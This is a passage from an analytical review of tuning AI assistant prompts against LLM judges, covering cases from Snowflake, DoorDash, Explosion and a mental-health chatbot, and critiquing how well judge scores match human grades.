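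The tuned prompt adds instructions for the judge to be careful about approving statements and to consider indirect evidence. Wrongful approvals fell from 2,504 to 1,088, while wrongful rejections rose from 561 to 624. With that many examples, the improvement can't be due to chance. The judge gives scores from 0 to 3, and a higher pass mark might have removed some of the same errors without tuning the prompt, but Snowflake doesn't report that comparison. The test also used a public benchmark instead of customers' data.

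### Prompts tuned against a judge

*Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage tuning of a grocery-shopping assistant from the delivery company DoorDash. The team first used GEPA to tune the judge against human labels, then tuned the assistant's prompts against the judge.

Their judge answers yes-or-no questions about what happened, such as whether the final cart contains every item the customer asked for, rather than rating general helpfulness. An item counts only if the assistant's selection of it appears in the log. This should help counter judges' tendency to accept an agent's own claim of success.

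Tuning raised the judge's agreement with people from 84.1% to 91.4% according to the paper's text, but from 88.5% to 93.5% according to a table. The figures differ because of the averaging: the lower pair matches a plain average over shopping, personalisation and conversation, while the table also includes safety, where agreement was 100% throughout, and weights the areas unequally. Herrera and colleagues don't say whether they measured agreement on cases that GEPA hadn't used, and agreement can be much higher on the tuning cases than on others, as it was for Wahi's judge.

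The assistant consists of several cooperating models, each with its own prompt. Tuning each prompt separately gave a score of 77.1% on 238 held-out conversations, and tuning them together gave 84.7%. Herrera and colleagues present this as an improvement, but they give no score for the original prompts, so the figures only compare two ways of tuning. Tuning the prompts together helped most on safety, where the pass rate was 88%, compared with 76% for separate tuning. The procedure rejects any change that makes safety worse, however much it improves the rest. When they tuned the prompts separately, the prompt for finding customers' preferences did not improve on new cases, apparently because of overfitting.

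Much of the test depends on simulation. If the tuned assistant does the same thing as the old one, the system replays the real customer's next message. Otherwise, a language model simulates the customer. The judge that guided the tuning also graded the results, and the paper includes no human grades or live test of the tuned assistant. The 84.7% therefore shows that the prompts score well with the judge, which is evidence of good performance only to the extent that the judge's grades still match human grades on the new conversations.

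The risk is greater when the judge is weak from the start. Explosion's *Engineering a human-aligned LLM evaluation workflow with Prodigy and DSPy* is a tutorial on summarising clinical reports, not an account of a live product, but many teams might copy its procedure. A reviewer graded 30 summaries, built an LLM judge and used it to tune the prompt. The judge's average score for summaries of 100 held-out reports rose from 53.90 to 68.07.

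The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the reviewer's. With 30 summaries, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the judge's scores may not have tracked the reviewer's at all. The reviewer's score also weighted completeness at 0.5 and accuracy at 0.3, while the judge's prompt reversed these weights. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference summary, hardly changed, but it correlated even less with the reviewer's scores, so it can't show whether quality improved. Explosion describes the result as a substantial improvement in quality, but testing that claim would have required the reviewer to grade some of the new summaries.

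Of these cases, only the mental-health chatbot from the previous section has published results from real users after tuning. Zhu and colleagues also report that next-day retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% during the eight tuning cycles, close to their corrected estimate of 13.2%. They don't count this as confirmation because the app was also changing in other ways.
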